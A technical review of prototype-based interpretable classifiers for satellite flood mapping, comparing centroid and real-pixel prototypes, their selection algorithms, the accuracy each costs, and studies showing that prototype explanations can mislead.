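Suppose the values are 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 12, and PAM starts with 0 and 1 as its two medoids. The other four values are 1, 8, 9 and 11 away from their nearest medoid, a total of 29. Swapping 0 for 10 makes the medoids 1 and 10 and reduces the total to 5. No further swap reduces it, so PAM stops.

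The result may not be the best possible. *OneBatchPAM* (de Mathelin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the total distance is at most five times the minimum when the distances obey the triangle inequality. In practice, it is often within 2% of the minimum.

Searching for the best swap takes a lot of computation. With n points there are k(n − k) possible swaps, and checking each one involves all n points, so a round takes about kn² operations, or roughly 100 trillion for 100 medoids and a million pixels. A faster version, FasterPAM, uses the fact that removing a medoid affects only the points that were nearest to it. It calculates the effect of removing each of the k medoids in one pass through the data, which cuts the work per round to about n². FasterPAM also makes any helpful swap as soon as it finds one.

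Even FasterPAM needs the distance between every pair of points. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels has about 2.1 billion pairs. A million pixels have 500 billion, and storing their distances at four bytes each would take two terabytes.

Several variants reduce this burden. FasterCLARA runs FasterPAM on small random samples and keeps the best result, but only the sampled points can become medoids. BanditPAM++ searches all the points and uses small batches to estimate which swaps are promising, but it has to compute new distances after each swap. OneBatchPAM computes the distances from all the points to a single random batch and uses them to evaluate every swap, so any point can still become a medoid. For 100 medoids and a million pixels, its batch size of 100 × log(kn) is about 1,840 points, which requires 1.8 billion distances, about as many as FasterPAM needs for one patch.

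De Mathelin and colleagues compared these methods on five datasets of 4,176 to 19,999 points, with 10, 50 and 100 medoids. They also included an alternating method, which works like Lloyd's algorithm but moves each centre to the medoid of its cluster instead of the mean.

| Method | Running time (FasterPAM = 100) | Total distance above FasterPAM's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FasterPAM | 100 | 0 |
| OneBatchPAM, weighted batch | 15.5 | 1.7 |
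| BanditPAM++, five swaps | 2,881 | 2.2 |
| FasterCLARA, five samples | 2.8 | 13.0 |
| Alternating method | 161 | 20.0 |

On five larger datasets, FasterPAM and BanditPAM++ could not finish in a reasonable time. OneBatchPAM could, and its total distance was lower than FasterCLARA's. However, the largest dataset had 581,011 points, fewer than the pixels in nine patches. A theoretical paper, *Local Search for Clustering in Almost-linear Time* (2025), presents a rule for choosing swaps under which the number of times points change cluster grows almost in proportion to n. The guarantees for earlier rules allowed this number to grow with n².

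De Mathelin and colleagues warn that sampling may leave a small group of points without a medoid if the group is far from all other points, because it may have no neighbours in the batch. In a flood map, an unusual kind of floodwater could form such a group. Clustering each class separately prevents land pixels from crowding out water pixels, but rare kinds of water could still be lost among common ones.

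### What IDSS+ stores

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of choosing real pixels for IDSS+. When they introduce the method, they say it can use "the nearest real pixels to each centroid as prototypes". They then name mini-batch k-means and k-medoids as the clustering algorithms, and their results table has a row for each.

It is unclear whether the k-means row in the table represents averages or real pixels. The paper says k-medoids is easier to interpret because its prototypes are real observations, which implies that the k-means version stores averages. But it also says that, after clustering, IDSS+ selects the latent features closest to each centroid along with the matching band values, which would mean the k-means version stores real pixels too. The first interpretation fits the comparison better, but if the second is right, the table compares two ways of choosing real pixels and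 provides no evidence about averages.

The description of the testing stage also leaves unclear whether IDSS+ compares a new pixel with centroids or with real training pixels, because Zhang and colleagues use the same symbol for the comparison vectors as for the centroids. If the system compares the pixel with a centroid but shows the user the nearest real pixel, the example shown only approximates the vector that determined the label.

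Zhang and colleagues cite the original PAM algorithm for k-medoids. PAM could not have handled every pixel of the WorldFloods training images, so they presumably used a sample or a faster variant. Either choice would affect which pixels became prototypes.

### Covering a class with balls

K-means and k-medoids, when they run on one class at a time, ignore the other classes. A water prototype can therefore land in the middle of a group of land pixels. Bien and Tibshirani designed their method to prevent this. They draw a ball of fixed radius ε around every candidate and look for a set of prototypes whose balls contain as many points of their own class, and as few points of other classes, as possible. The method minimises

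(points not covered by their own class) + (wrong coverings) + λ × (number of prototypes)

The last term has little weight, since λ is usually 1/n, and mainly discourages unnecessary prototypes. This is a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy approximation:

1. For each candidate, count the points of its own class that its ball would newly cover.
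2. Subtract the number of points of other classes inside the ball, and then subtract λ.
3. Add the candidate with the highest result to the prototypes.
4. Repeat until no candidate has a positive result.

Suppose water pixels lie at 1, 2, 3 and 5, land pixels lie at 6, 7 and 8, and the radius is 1.5. With seven points, λ is 1/7.

| Candidate | Own class newly covered | Other class covered | Result |
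|---|---|---|---|
| Water at 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Water at 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Water at 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Water at 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Land at 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Land at 7 | 3 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Land at 8 | 2 | 0 | 1.86 |

The method picks water at 2 and land at 7, in either order, and stops. It leaves the water pixel at 5 uncovered because a ball there would also contain land. K-medoids with two prototypes for water would choose 2 and 5 because it ignores the land at 6. In a simulation with three overlapping classes, Bien and Tibshirani found that k-medoids produced an erratic boundary for the same reason.

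This behaviour should help with the label errors in WorldFloods. A land pixel that an analyst marked as water usually has many correctly labelled land pixels around it, so its ball would be heavily penalised and the method would reject the pixel. K-medoids and nearest-member selection lack this protection.

The same penalty could cause missed floods. Land is far more common than water in the training images, and the method counts every pixel equally. Shallow water that resembles wet ground might have so many land pixels nearby that the method would not select a water prototype there. Sampling equal numbers of pixels from each class before selection would reduce this risk.

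The method itself chooses how many prototypes each class gets. In the digits data, the first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and wrongly covered only four other digits. The most accurate version kept 7 ones but 493 zeros, because people write zeros in many more ways. That version kept 3,372 prototypes in all, but each one after the first 458 covered only one new image, so most of them recorded individual cases and summarised nothing.

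The number of prototypes that set cover keeps depends heavily on the radius. On a set of diabetes records, Bien and Tibshirani's set cover method kept 12 prototypes and k-medoids kept 194. In Tan and colleagues' comparison on a diabetes dataset with 461 training records, set cover kept all 461 and k-medoids kept six. Set cover also needs distances between points of different classes, so its computation grows with n² as well.

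### Density peaks in xDNN

Angelov and Soares (2019), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, select prototypes in a single pass, without a table of distances. They define the density of a point x in a class with mean μ and variance σ² as

D(x) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − μ‖²/σ²)

The density is 1 at the class mean and falls with distance from it. For each class, xDNN works through the training images in order:

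1. Make the first image a prototype.
2. For each later image, update the mean and variance, and calculate the densities of the image and the existing prototypes.
3. If the image's density is at least as high as that of every prototype, or at least as low, make it a new prototype.
4. Otherwise, assign the image to its nearest prototype.

Suppose that the class mean is 3, the variance is 4, and there are prototypes at 5 and 7, with densities of 0.5 and 0.2. A new image at 4 has a density of 0.8, above both, and becomes a prototype. An image at 9 has a density of 0.1, below both, and also becomes a prototype. An image at 5.5 has a density of 0.39, between those of the two existing prototypes, and joins the prototype at 5.

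Angelov and Soares call the prototypes local peaks of the data density, but this formula has only one peak, at the class mean. The rule in step 3 selects images that are more typical or more unusual than every earlier image. A land pixel labelled as water would often be far from the mean of the water class, and would become a prototype for that reason. The order of the images also matters, because an image that qualifies early might not qualify later.

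Angelov and Soares describe the prototypes as actual training images, but this is only partly true of the vectors. When an image joins a prototype in step 4, xDNN blends the image's features into the prototype's vector but keeps the same picture to represent it. xDNN therefore compares new images with something close to an average, which can differ more from the features of the displayed image as more images join.

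### Projection onto training patches

K-medoids and set cover choose from fixed latent vectors. Another approach lets a network learn its prototypes freely and turns them into real examples afterwards. Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *ProtoSeg*, applied this idea, which comes from an image classifier called ProtoPNet, to semantic segmentation. ProtoSeg starts with ten prototypes per class, each a list of 64 numbers, and proceeds as follows:

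1. Train the new layers and the prototypes while the pretrained part of the network stays fixed.
2. Train the network and the prototypes together. An extra training goal pushes prototypes of the same class to respond to different parts of an object.
3. Replace each prototype with the latent vector of the nearest patch in the training images. This step is called projection.
4. Remove duplicates, which arise when two prototypes land on the same patch.
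5. Adjust the weights that turn similarities into class scores, remove prototypes that aren't specific to their class, and adjust the weights again.

A patch here is one position on the network's coarse internal grid, which corresponds to an area of the image rather than a single pixel. The user might see a bus's window or a cat's nose. Removing duplicate prototypes reduced their number from 210 to 201 on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 21 classes, and from 190 to 188 on Cityscapes. Accuracy did not fall on either dataset.

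Training puts a learned prototype wherever it best helps to separate the classes, which may be far from any real patch. Projecting it onto a real patch can then move it a long way. Because the prototype isn't a cluster average, the factor of two that limits the loss for a cluster's best member doesn't apply.

*Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to four scales. Its system, ScaleProtoSeg, learns three prototypes per class at each scale, so that some respond to small details and others to larger areas. It projects each prototype onto the nearest training vector at the same scale. On Pascal VOC, all 252 prototypes, 12 for each of the 21 classes, remained after the check for duplicates.

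After projection, ScaleProtoSeg freezes the prototypes and the main network. This keeps the prototypes real, because if the network changed, it would compute a different latent vector for the same training patch, and the stored vector would no longer match the patch that the user sees. For the same reason, anyone who retrains the U-Net in IDSS+ must recompute the prototypes' latent vectors.

ScaleProtoSeg then learns three groups of prototypes for each class. A group's score is a weighted geometric mean of its prototypes' similarities to the new patch, so it is high only when all the prototypes with substantial weight match. Because the system combines the similarities rather than the prototype vectors, each prototype is still a real patch. A pixel classifier could summarise several real pixels in the same way, without averaging them.

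### Typical or borderline examples

Anyone who chooses real examples must also decide what the examples should illustrate. A medoid is typical of its group. Older methods for shrinking the training set of a nearest-neighbour classifier tend to keep points close to the boundary between classes, because those points determine where the labels change. Bien and Tibshirani prefer examples from areas where one class dominates, because they want to help people understand the data.

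Wang, Liu and colleagues built an image classifier, ST-ProtoPNet, that uses prototypes both near the boundary between classes and far from it. One branch pushes prototypes of different classes apart, and the other pulls them towards the boundary. Projection then replaces each prototype with its nearest training patch. The classifier adds the scores of the two branches. In tests on birds, cars and dogs, the prototypes far from the boundary sometimes showed the background instead of the object, while those near it mostly showed parts of the object.

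For a flood map, typical examples would include open lakes and wide brown rivers. Borderline examples would include wet fields, shaded ground and the edges of thin cloud, where an analyst is more likely to question the label. The WorldFloods labels are also least reliable in these places, so a person needs to check a borderline prototype's label before it can count as evidence.

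## The objection that neither kind explains the decision

Whether the prototypes are centroids or real pixels, the U-Net computes a latent vector for the new pixel, and the prototypes with the nearest vectors vote on its class. Sceptics object that two latent vectors can be close even when a person would see no likeness between the pixels. In that case, a prototype shows the user which example the system used but not why.

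In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) set out the condition that a prototype explanation must meet, which is that the model rates two image patches as similar exactly when a human does. A model can fail this condition by matching patches that look unrelated to a person or by separating patches that look the same.

### Why correct labels are not enough

High accuracy doesn't prove that the matches make sense. A network could give all water pixels one latent vector and all land pixels another. Its votes would always be right, but every water prototype would be equally close to every water pixel, so the choice of which ten to show the user would be arbitrary. A clear mountain lake could appear as the reason for labelling a muddy street as water.

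The U-Net in IDSS was not trained to make distances between latent vectors meaningful. Its original last layer turns the 64 latent numbers into three class scores, so a latent vector can change in at least 61 independent directions without affecting any score, even though those changes affect its distance to the prototypes. Much of what determines the ten nearest prototypes may therefore be a by-product of training. The methods of Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are less open to this objection because they train the network on its similarity to the centroids.

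*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) raises a different problem. In a space with many dimensions, all points are far apart and straight-line distance loses its meaning. Eight of the 14 prototype models it covers use straight-line distance. For two vectors of length 1 pointing in random directions in 64 dimensions, the squared distance averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so about 95% of pairs fall between 1.5 and 2.5. Latent vectors from a trained network are far from random, which makes the problem milder in practice.

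Some models compare angles instead of distances. For vectors of length 1, the nearest prototype is always the one at the smallest angle. A person can't tell from either measure what the 64 numbers represent.

### A bird's head on its stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, the image classifier that ProtoSeg's projection step comes from. ProtoPNet compares each prototype with every position on its internal grid and keeps the highest similarity. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these similarities. For each prototype, the user sees its training patch next to the part of the new image that matched it best.

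The team trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different feature extractor, on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The first experiment tried to move a match to an absurd place:

1. Take a correctly classified test image and a prototype that matches a sensible part of it, such as the bird's head.
2. Choose another part of the image, such as the stomach.
3. Adjust the pixels in those two areas in 40 small steps that raise the prototype's similarity to the stomach and lower its similarity to the head.
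4. Keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the original, about 3% of the full range.

People can't see the difference, and the models still classified the species correctly. But the prototype of a head now matched the stomach, and in one example the similarity was higher than it had been for the real head.

To measure how often this works, the team tried to move the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified images. They counted an image as a success if at least one of the five moved, which is easier than moving a particular one. They then repeated the test on models given adversarial training, in which a network learns from images containing noise designed to fool it.

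| Feature extractor | Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Images with a moved prototype (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the moves but cost about 20 percentage points of accuracy.

### Compression traces as hidden evidence

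Noise of this kind doesn't arise by accident, so the second experiment used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all their images to 20% quality and trained new models on the mix of compressed and uncompressed images. A dataset assembled from several sources could easily contain a similar pattern.

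| Feature extractor | Accuracy, same species compressed in the test (%) | Accuracy, no compression in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

When the team removed the compression from a test image, the similarity scores of its best-matching prototypes dropped sharply, and other prototypes often replaced them as the best matches. The models had learned to use compression traces as a clue to the species. With that clue, they were more accurate than the models trained on ordinary photographs, which scored between 75.8% and 79.6%.

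This result is more troubling than the first because the explanation looked normal. It showed part of a bird beside a similar part of another bird, with no sign of the compression.

The team partly fixed the problem by compressing images at random during training, regardless of species. Accuracy then differed by less than two points between the two test sets, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not completely stable.

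Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but don't dispute that prototypes are useful. They note that people easily spot a bad match between birds but would struggle to do so with medical scans. Satellite pixels are more like the scans, since most of the 13 bands are invisible to the human eye.

### Changes outside the highlighted area

ProtoPNet highlights the area where a prototype matches best, and a user will naturally assume that this area produced the match. However, the latent vector there also depends on pixels farther away. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the effect on the same bird photographs:

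1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity to the image, and draw a box around the area it matches best.
2. Leave the pixels inside the box alone, and adjust those outside it in 40 small steps that reduce the prototype's similarity.
3. Run the altered image through the model and compare the results.

If the box contained everything that mattered, the match would stay the same. The benchmark has three main measures:

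- **Location change (PLC)** is 1 minus the IoU of the boxes before and after the alteration.
- **Activation change (PAC)** is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls.
- **Rank change (PRC)** is the number of additional prototypes from wrong species that overtake it.

Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and three related models, and tried to repair the fault by covering random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. For every model except TesNet, the best version was also penalised during training for any difference between the similarity map of the full image and that of an image showing only the highlighted area.

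| Model | Training | PLC (%) | PAC (%) | PRC | Accuracy before and after alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Ordinary | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4, 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet | Repaired | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5, 74.0 |
| TesNet | Ordinary | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6, 75.8 |
| TesNet | Repaired | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6, 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | Ordinary | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8, 76.0 |
| ProtoPool | Repaired | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2, 77.4 |
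| ProtoTree | Ordinary | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5, 70.4 |
| ProtoTree | Repaired | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9, 78.0 |

In the ordinary ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box could reduce the similarity score by almost a quarter. The repair nearly eliminated this effect without reducing accuracy on unaltered images, but its extra goal made training take about 40% longer. The repair did little to reduce the effect in ProtoPool.

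The design of the network also matters. TesNet was robust from the start, and the team suspects this is because it doesn't use straight-line distance to measure similarity. ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 7.0% with VGG16 as the feature extractor, probably because each latent vector in VGG16 depends on a smaller area of the image (its receptive field). Accuracy was also lower, at 71.0%.

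### Tests since 2025

The weakness persists in newer work. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retested ProtoPNet and ProtoPool alongside a later model, PIPNet, on photographs of birds, other animals and cars. They made small changes to brightness, contrast and colour all at once, and added slight noise, blur and mild JPEG compression, but used no crafted noise. They concluded that ProtoPNet tends to rely on simple, low-level features when the classes are easy to tell apart.

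PIPNet was the most stable of the three. It is trained to assign two altered views of the same patch to the same prototype. But PIPNet has no stored prototype vectors, because each of its prototypes is one of the network's output channels. Its stability is therefore weak support for systems that compare new cases with stored examples.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether the stored examples need to resemble the new image. They took ProtoViT, a bird classifier with real training patches as prototypes, and replaced each prototype with the closest patch from photographs of cars. After some further training, the model with the best of three feature extractors still named 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the swap. Accuracy with the other two fell from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the most important match was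 between a bird's eye and a car headlight.

The further training matters because it could adjust how much weight ProtoViT gave each car patch, and the neighbour vote in IDSS has no such weights. Even so, the experiment shows that a real photograph can serve as a prototype because its latent vector is in the right place, whatever the photograph depicts. Baniecki and Biecek warn that users may overlook this because they tend to find a resemblance when a system shows two patches side by side.

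*ProtoQuant* (2026) still used the three measures from the benchmark of Sacha and colleagues. *OPAL* (2026) tested whether prototypes stay on the same part of an object when the image changes slightly. It could run this test on only one of its five image collections, the bird photographs, because the test needs labels for body parts. Water has no labelled parts, so flood mapping would need a different test.

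### What carries over to flood pixels

A flood mapper labels every pixel separately, so no prototype can shift from one part of an image to another as the bird's head did. But the cause of the problem remains, because a U-Net is also a convolutional network and each of its latent vectors depends on the surrounding pixels.

A single pixel's latent vector can depend on a large area of the image. If a U-Net halves the resolution three times and applies two layers with 3 × 3 windows at each resolution, that area is about 100 pixels wide, or one kilometre on the ground in a Sentinel-2 image.

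Even the way IDSS cuts up a satellite image can affect the result. A pixel at the edge of a 256 by 256 patch loses part of its surroundings, and the network fills the gap with artificial values. If the image were cut elsewhere, the same pixel could get a different latent vector and different nearest prototypes.

Sacha and colleagues' test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could keep a pixel's 13 band values fixed, alter the rest of the patch, and count how many of the ten nearest prototypes change. Zhang and colleagues report no such test for IDSS or IDSS+, so the size of the effect in flood maps is unknown.

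The JPEG experiment may also have a counterpart here. If most of the training images with large floods came from hazy days, the U-Net could learn to treat haze as evidence of water. A printed rule might show this as unusually high blue reflectance, but it lists only the band values of one pixel or the averages of a cluster, so it could not show a clue that lay in the pattern of neighbouring pixels.

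### A pixel that fits the water rule but gets the label land

An invented example shows how the printed rule and the computation can differ. Suppose a latent vector has two numbers, the near-infrared reflectance of the pixel and the average near-infrared reflectance of its eight neighbours. To keep the arithmetic simple, the vectors keep their original lengths, and one prototype determines the label.

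The water prototype is (0.04, 0.05) and the land prototype is (0.25, 0.30). Two new pixels both have a reflectance of 0.05, but one lies in a lake and the other among bright fields.

| New pixel | Latent vector | Squared distance to water | Squared distance to land | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a lake | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.0001 | 0.1025 | Water |
| Among fields | (0.05, 0.30) | 0.0626 | 0.0400 | Land |

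The printed rules would be "IF near infrared ~ 0.04 THEN water" and "IF near infrared ~ 0.25 THEN land". The second pixel clearly fits the water rule, yet the system labels it land. Anyone who read only the rules would think the system had made an arithmetic mistake.

The system may well have been right. A dark pixel among bright fields could be the shadow of a barn, and using the surroundings to recognise such cases is one of the main reasons for choosing a U-Net. It could also be a small flooded hollow. The user can't tell which from the rules, because they leave out the number that determined the label.

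This gap could be measured by finding the ten prototypes with the most similar band values for each test pixel, taking a vote among their labels, and comparing the result with the label from the latent vectors. A high rate of agreement would make the printed rules a reasonable summary of the system's behaviour, although they would still not describe how it computes the label.

### Surroundings that only a real pixel has

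Using real pixels as prototypes doesn't by itself explain the classifier's decision. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new pixel in the north-west of the United Kingdom whose closest prototype is a water pixel from the south-east. The user can see the prototype's location and 13 band values, but the latent vector that made it the closest also depended on the land or water around the prototype.

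A real pixel has surroundings that the system could show. The system could display the square kilometre around the prototype beside the square kilometre around the new pixel, and the user might notice that both lie along a river bend or under thin cloud. A centroid averages pixels from many places, so it has no surroundings of its own, and the system could only show the surroundings of some of its member pixels. This gives real pixels an advantage if the system shows their surroundings as well as the pixels themselves.

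The car experiment suggests that such displays can mislead. Two patches of countryside nearly always have something in common, and the user can't tell whether that shared feature is what made their latent vectors similar.

IDSS+ also plots the latent space with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions. One plot shows a water pixel, mislabelled as land, surrounded by land prototypes. Zhang and colleagues say this explains the error. A sceptic would object that the plot only shows the vote visually, without explaining why the U-Net put a water pixel among land prototypes. UMAP also distorts distances, so the plot is only a rough guide to which prototypes were nearest.

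### Treating similarity as a separate problem

Defenders of prototypes concede part of the objection. In *IDEAL*, Angelov and colleagues acknowledge that prototype methods often rely on "non-interpretable similarity metrics" and call this a separate open problem. Their classifier first computes latent vectors, then selects prototypes and makes the decision from the similarities. They claim interpretability only for the second stage.

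The division is useful because it shows that the user can inspect the ten prototypes, their labels and the count of votes, which are the actual decision procedure from the latent vectors onwards. But the hard part of flood mapping is telling muddy water from wet soil or shadow, and that happens mostly in the first stage, which produces the latent vectors.

One proposed solution is an interpretable feature extractor. Angelov et al. and Zhang et al. both point to B-cos networks, whose training encourages the weights to align with the input. IDSS+ can use any segmentation network as its feature extractor, so a B-cos network could in principle replace the U-Net, but Zhang et al. did not try this.

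A user would then need to understand two latent vectors, one for the new pixel and one for the prototype. If the prototype is a real pixel, the system could trace its vector back to one satellite image, but if it is a centroid, the system would have to trace the vector of every pixel in the cluster and summarise the results.

### Deciding on the band values themselves

The most direct reply is to drop the latent space. When Zhang and colleagues applied xDNN to flood mapping in 2022, xDNN compared pixels by their 13 band values, so its rules contain the same values it uses to classify. A rule therefore explains the decision, as long as the user reads it correctly. A pixel gets the label of the prototype it is most similar to overall, so it can differ noticeably from the winning rule in one band if it is close in the others.

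The price in accuracy looks small at first. xDNN's water IoU of 71.50% was less than one percentage point below the U-Net's. It also beat a simple convolutional network with 260,000 weights, which scored 71.12%. The errors are of different kinds, however. The IoU and recall scores imply the following counts for every 100 water pixels in the test maps:

| Method | Water pixels missed | Other pixels labelled as water |
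|---|---|---|
| xDNN on band values | 9.7 | 26.3 |
| U-Net | 4.6 | 31.8 |

xDNN raised fewer false alarms but missed more than twice as much water, which is the worse error in an emergency.

xDNN also had help. Before it labelled any pixels, Zhang and colleagues used the WorldFloods model to remove the clouds, so a user who asked why the system had discarded a pixel as cloud would get no rule in reply. The score of 71.50% therefore belongs to a combination of an existing model and readable rules. Zhang and colleagues give no result for xDNN without the cloud removal, and none for k-means or k-medoids on band values, which would show how much accuracy the prototypes of IDSS and IDSS+ lose when the printed numbers make the decision.

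## What real pixels cost in accuracy

Replacing a centroid with a real example nearly always raises the clustering cost, but it doesn't necessarily produce more wrong labels. Three projects have measured the effect by scoring the same system with both kinds of prototype. Zhang and colleagues did this for flood pixels with IDSS+, and Wang and colleagues for photographs with DNC. The largest set of comparisons is in *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2023), the first version of the IDEAL paper.

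IDEAL takes latent vectors of the training images from an existing network, clusters them with k-means within each class, and gives a new image the label of the single nearest prototype. In the version with real examples, the training image nearest to each centroid replaces it. Some networks were frozen, or left as they came from pretraining, and others were finetuned, or trained further on the task's images. Most of the tests used a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into small squares and relates every square to all the others. ViT-L is a larger version.

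| Data and measure | Feature extractor | Centroids (%) | Real examples (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldFloods, water IoU | U-Net trained on WorldFloods | 74.52 | 74.50 | 0.02 |
| WorldFloods, mIoU | U-Net trained on WorldFloods | 81.90 | 81.71 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, accuracy | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 76.49 | 76.37 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | ViT-L, frozen | 96.48 | 95.62 | 0.86 |
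| CIFAR-10, accuracy | ViT, frozen | 95.59 | 94.04 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | ViT-L, frozen | 82.18 | 78.75 | 3.43 |
| STL-10, accuracy | ViT-L, frozen | 99.71 | 99.56 | 0.15 |
| Pets, accuracy | ViT-L, frozen | 95.78 | 94.76 | 1.02 |
| Caltech-101, accuracy | ViT-L, frozen | 96.08 | 93.74 | 2.34 |
| EuroSAT, accuracy | ViT-L, frozen | 88.93 | 83.97 | 4.96 |
| CUB birds, F1 | VGG-16, frozen | 80.01 | 72.11 | 7.90 |
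| CUB birds, F1 | VGG-16, finetuned | 81.98 | 78.90 | 3.08 |
| CUB birds, F1 | ResNet-50, frozen | 80.10 | 72.64 | 7.46 |
| CUB birds, F1 | ResNet-50, finetuned | 79.38 | 80.05 | −0.67 |
| CUB birds, F1 | ViT, frozen | 90.67 | 88.57 | 2.10 |
| CUB birds, F1 | ViT, finetuned | 92.85 | 92.80 | 0.05 |

EuroSAT consists of Sentinel-2 scenes, each labelled with one land use. The two CIFAR datasets, STL-10 and Caltech-101 show everyday objects and animals, and Pets shows 37 breeds of cats and dogs. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is related to IoU but counts correct detections (TP) twice.

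Using real examples instead of centroids lowered accuracy by 0.15 to 7.90 points when the network was frozen. When the network had been trained on the task, accuracy fell by at most 0.19 points, except with VGG-16. On CUB images to which other researchers had added misleading marks, real examples sometimes scored higher than centroids.

### Two hundredths of a point on flood maps

The 0.02-point difference in water IoU amounts to about two in every 10,000 pixels that either the model or the reference map marks as water. Using real pixels lowered IoU slightly more on land, from 82.72% to 82.54%, and on cloud, from 88.46% to 88.10%.

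Both versions of IDSS+ beat the U-Net's water IoU of 72.95% but fell short of its cloud IoU of 89.67%. Zhang and colleagues report an mIoU of 81.71% for the U-Net, the same as for the real-pixel version, although the U-Net's three class scores average 81.73%. On these figures, a user who was content with the U-Net could switch to real-pixel prototypes and lose almost no overall accuracy.

The comparison can't show which kind of prototype is better, because the paper gives only one score for each version and no error bars. Mini-batch k-means starts from random centres, so another run would produce different prototypes and a slightly different score. As a rough guide to how much such scores vary, the 2022 paper on IDSS lists a water IoU of 72.42% for the U-Net of Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, and the 2024 paper lists 72.95%. This 0.53-point difference is 26 times the gap between k-means and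 k-medoids on water and almost three times their gap in mIoU.

The large number of test pixels doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they come from 11 maps of five floods, and neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. One wide muddy river could determine which version scores higher. Scores for each map would show whether centroids are more accurate consistently or only on one or two maps.

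The comparison may slightly favour centroids, because the team chose 100 prototypes per class after trying several numbers with k-means on the reported data. One passage in the paper also suggests that the k-means version stores the pixels nearest to its centroids, in which case both rows describe real pixels.

Models with equal IoU scores can also miss different amounts of water, which matters in an emergency. Suppose an area has 100 water pixels. A model that misses 5 of them and wrongly labels 27.5 others as water has an IoU of 95/127.5, or 74.5%. A model that misses 10 and wrongly adds 20.8 has an IoU of 90/120.8, which is also 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of prototype by IoU but not by recall, so a model using real pixels could miss more or less water than one using centroids.

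### Larger losses with frozen networks

The IDEAL results are easier to interpret because Angelov and colleagues ran each test five times. In all six comparisons with ViT-L, the accuracy loss is larger than the sum of the two scores' standard deviations. Even the 0.15-point loss on STL-10 is probably real, since the standard deviations there were 0.02 and 0.05.

When accuracy is close to 100%, a drop of a few percentage points can be a large relative increase in mistakes. On Caltech-101, the error rate rose from 3.92% to 6.26%, which is 60% more mistakes. Mistakes increased by 45% on EuroSAT, 24% on CIFAR-10 and Pets, and 19% on CIFAR-100, but by only half a per cent in the DNC test on ImageNet.

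The Pets comparison may understate the loss. The results list 365 prototypes for the centroids and 740 for the real images, but give both as 9.92% of the training set. That percentage matches 365, while 740 would be about 20%. The 740 could be a typing error, but it is also exactly 20 images for each of the 37 breeds, so the test may have used twice as many real prototypes. Extra prototypes usually improve accuracy, so with equal numbers the real images might have lost more than 1.02 points.

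Small clusters probably add to the losses. The team used one prototype for every ten training images in most tests and one for every five in CIFAR-100, so a typical cluster had only ten or five members. In 64 independent dimensions, the total squared distance from a cluster's points to its best member is about 1.5 times the total to the mean when the cluster has 1,000 points, and about 1.7 times when it has ten. IDSS+ has 100 clusters per class on a dataset of hundreds of images, so each cluster can contain thousands of pixels, unless the clustering used only a small sample.

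### Anchoring centroids before training ends

Wang and colleagues took a different approach with DNC. They switched to real images while the network was still learning, which gave it time to adapt. Their procedure for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, with four centroids per class that follow the changing latent vectors.
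2. Find the training image whose latent vector makes the smallest angle with each centroid, and anchor the centroid to that image.
3. Train for ten more epochs. Whenever the network changes, recompute the latent vectors of the anchor images and use them as the prototypes.

Step 3 keeps each vector matched to its image while the network rearranges its latent space around the chosen images. Training pulls other images of the class towards the anchor, so an anchor that starts off-centre in its cluster can end up closer to the middle.

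Accuracy was 76.37% with anchored images and 76.49% with centroids throughout, a difference of about 60 of the 50,000 validation images. Across three training runs, the centroid version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.09 points, so a loss of 0.12 points could easily be chance. The anchored version scored slightly higher than an ordinary ResNet-50, which reached 76.20%.

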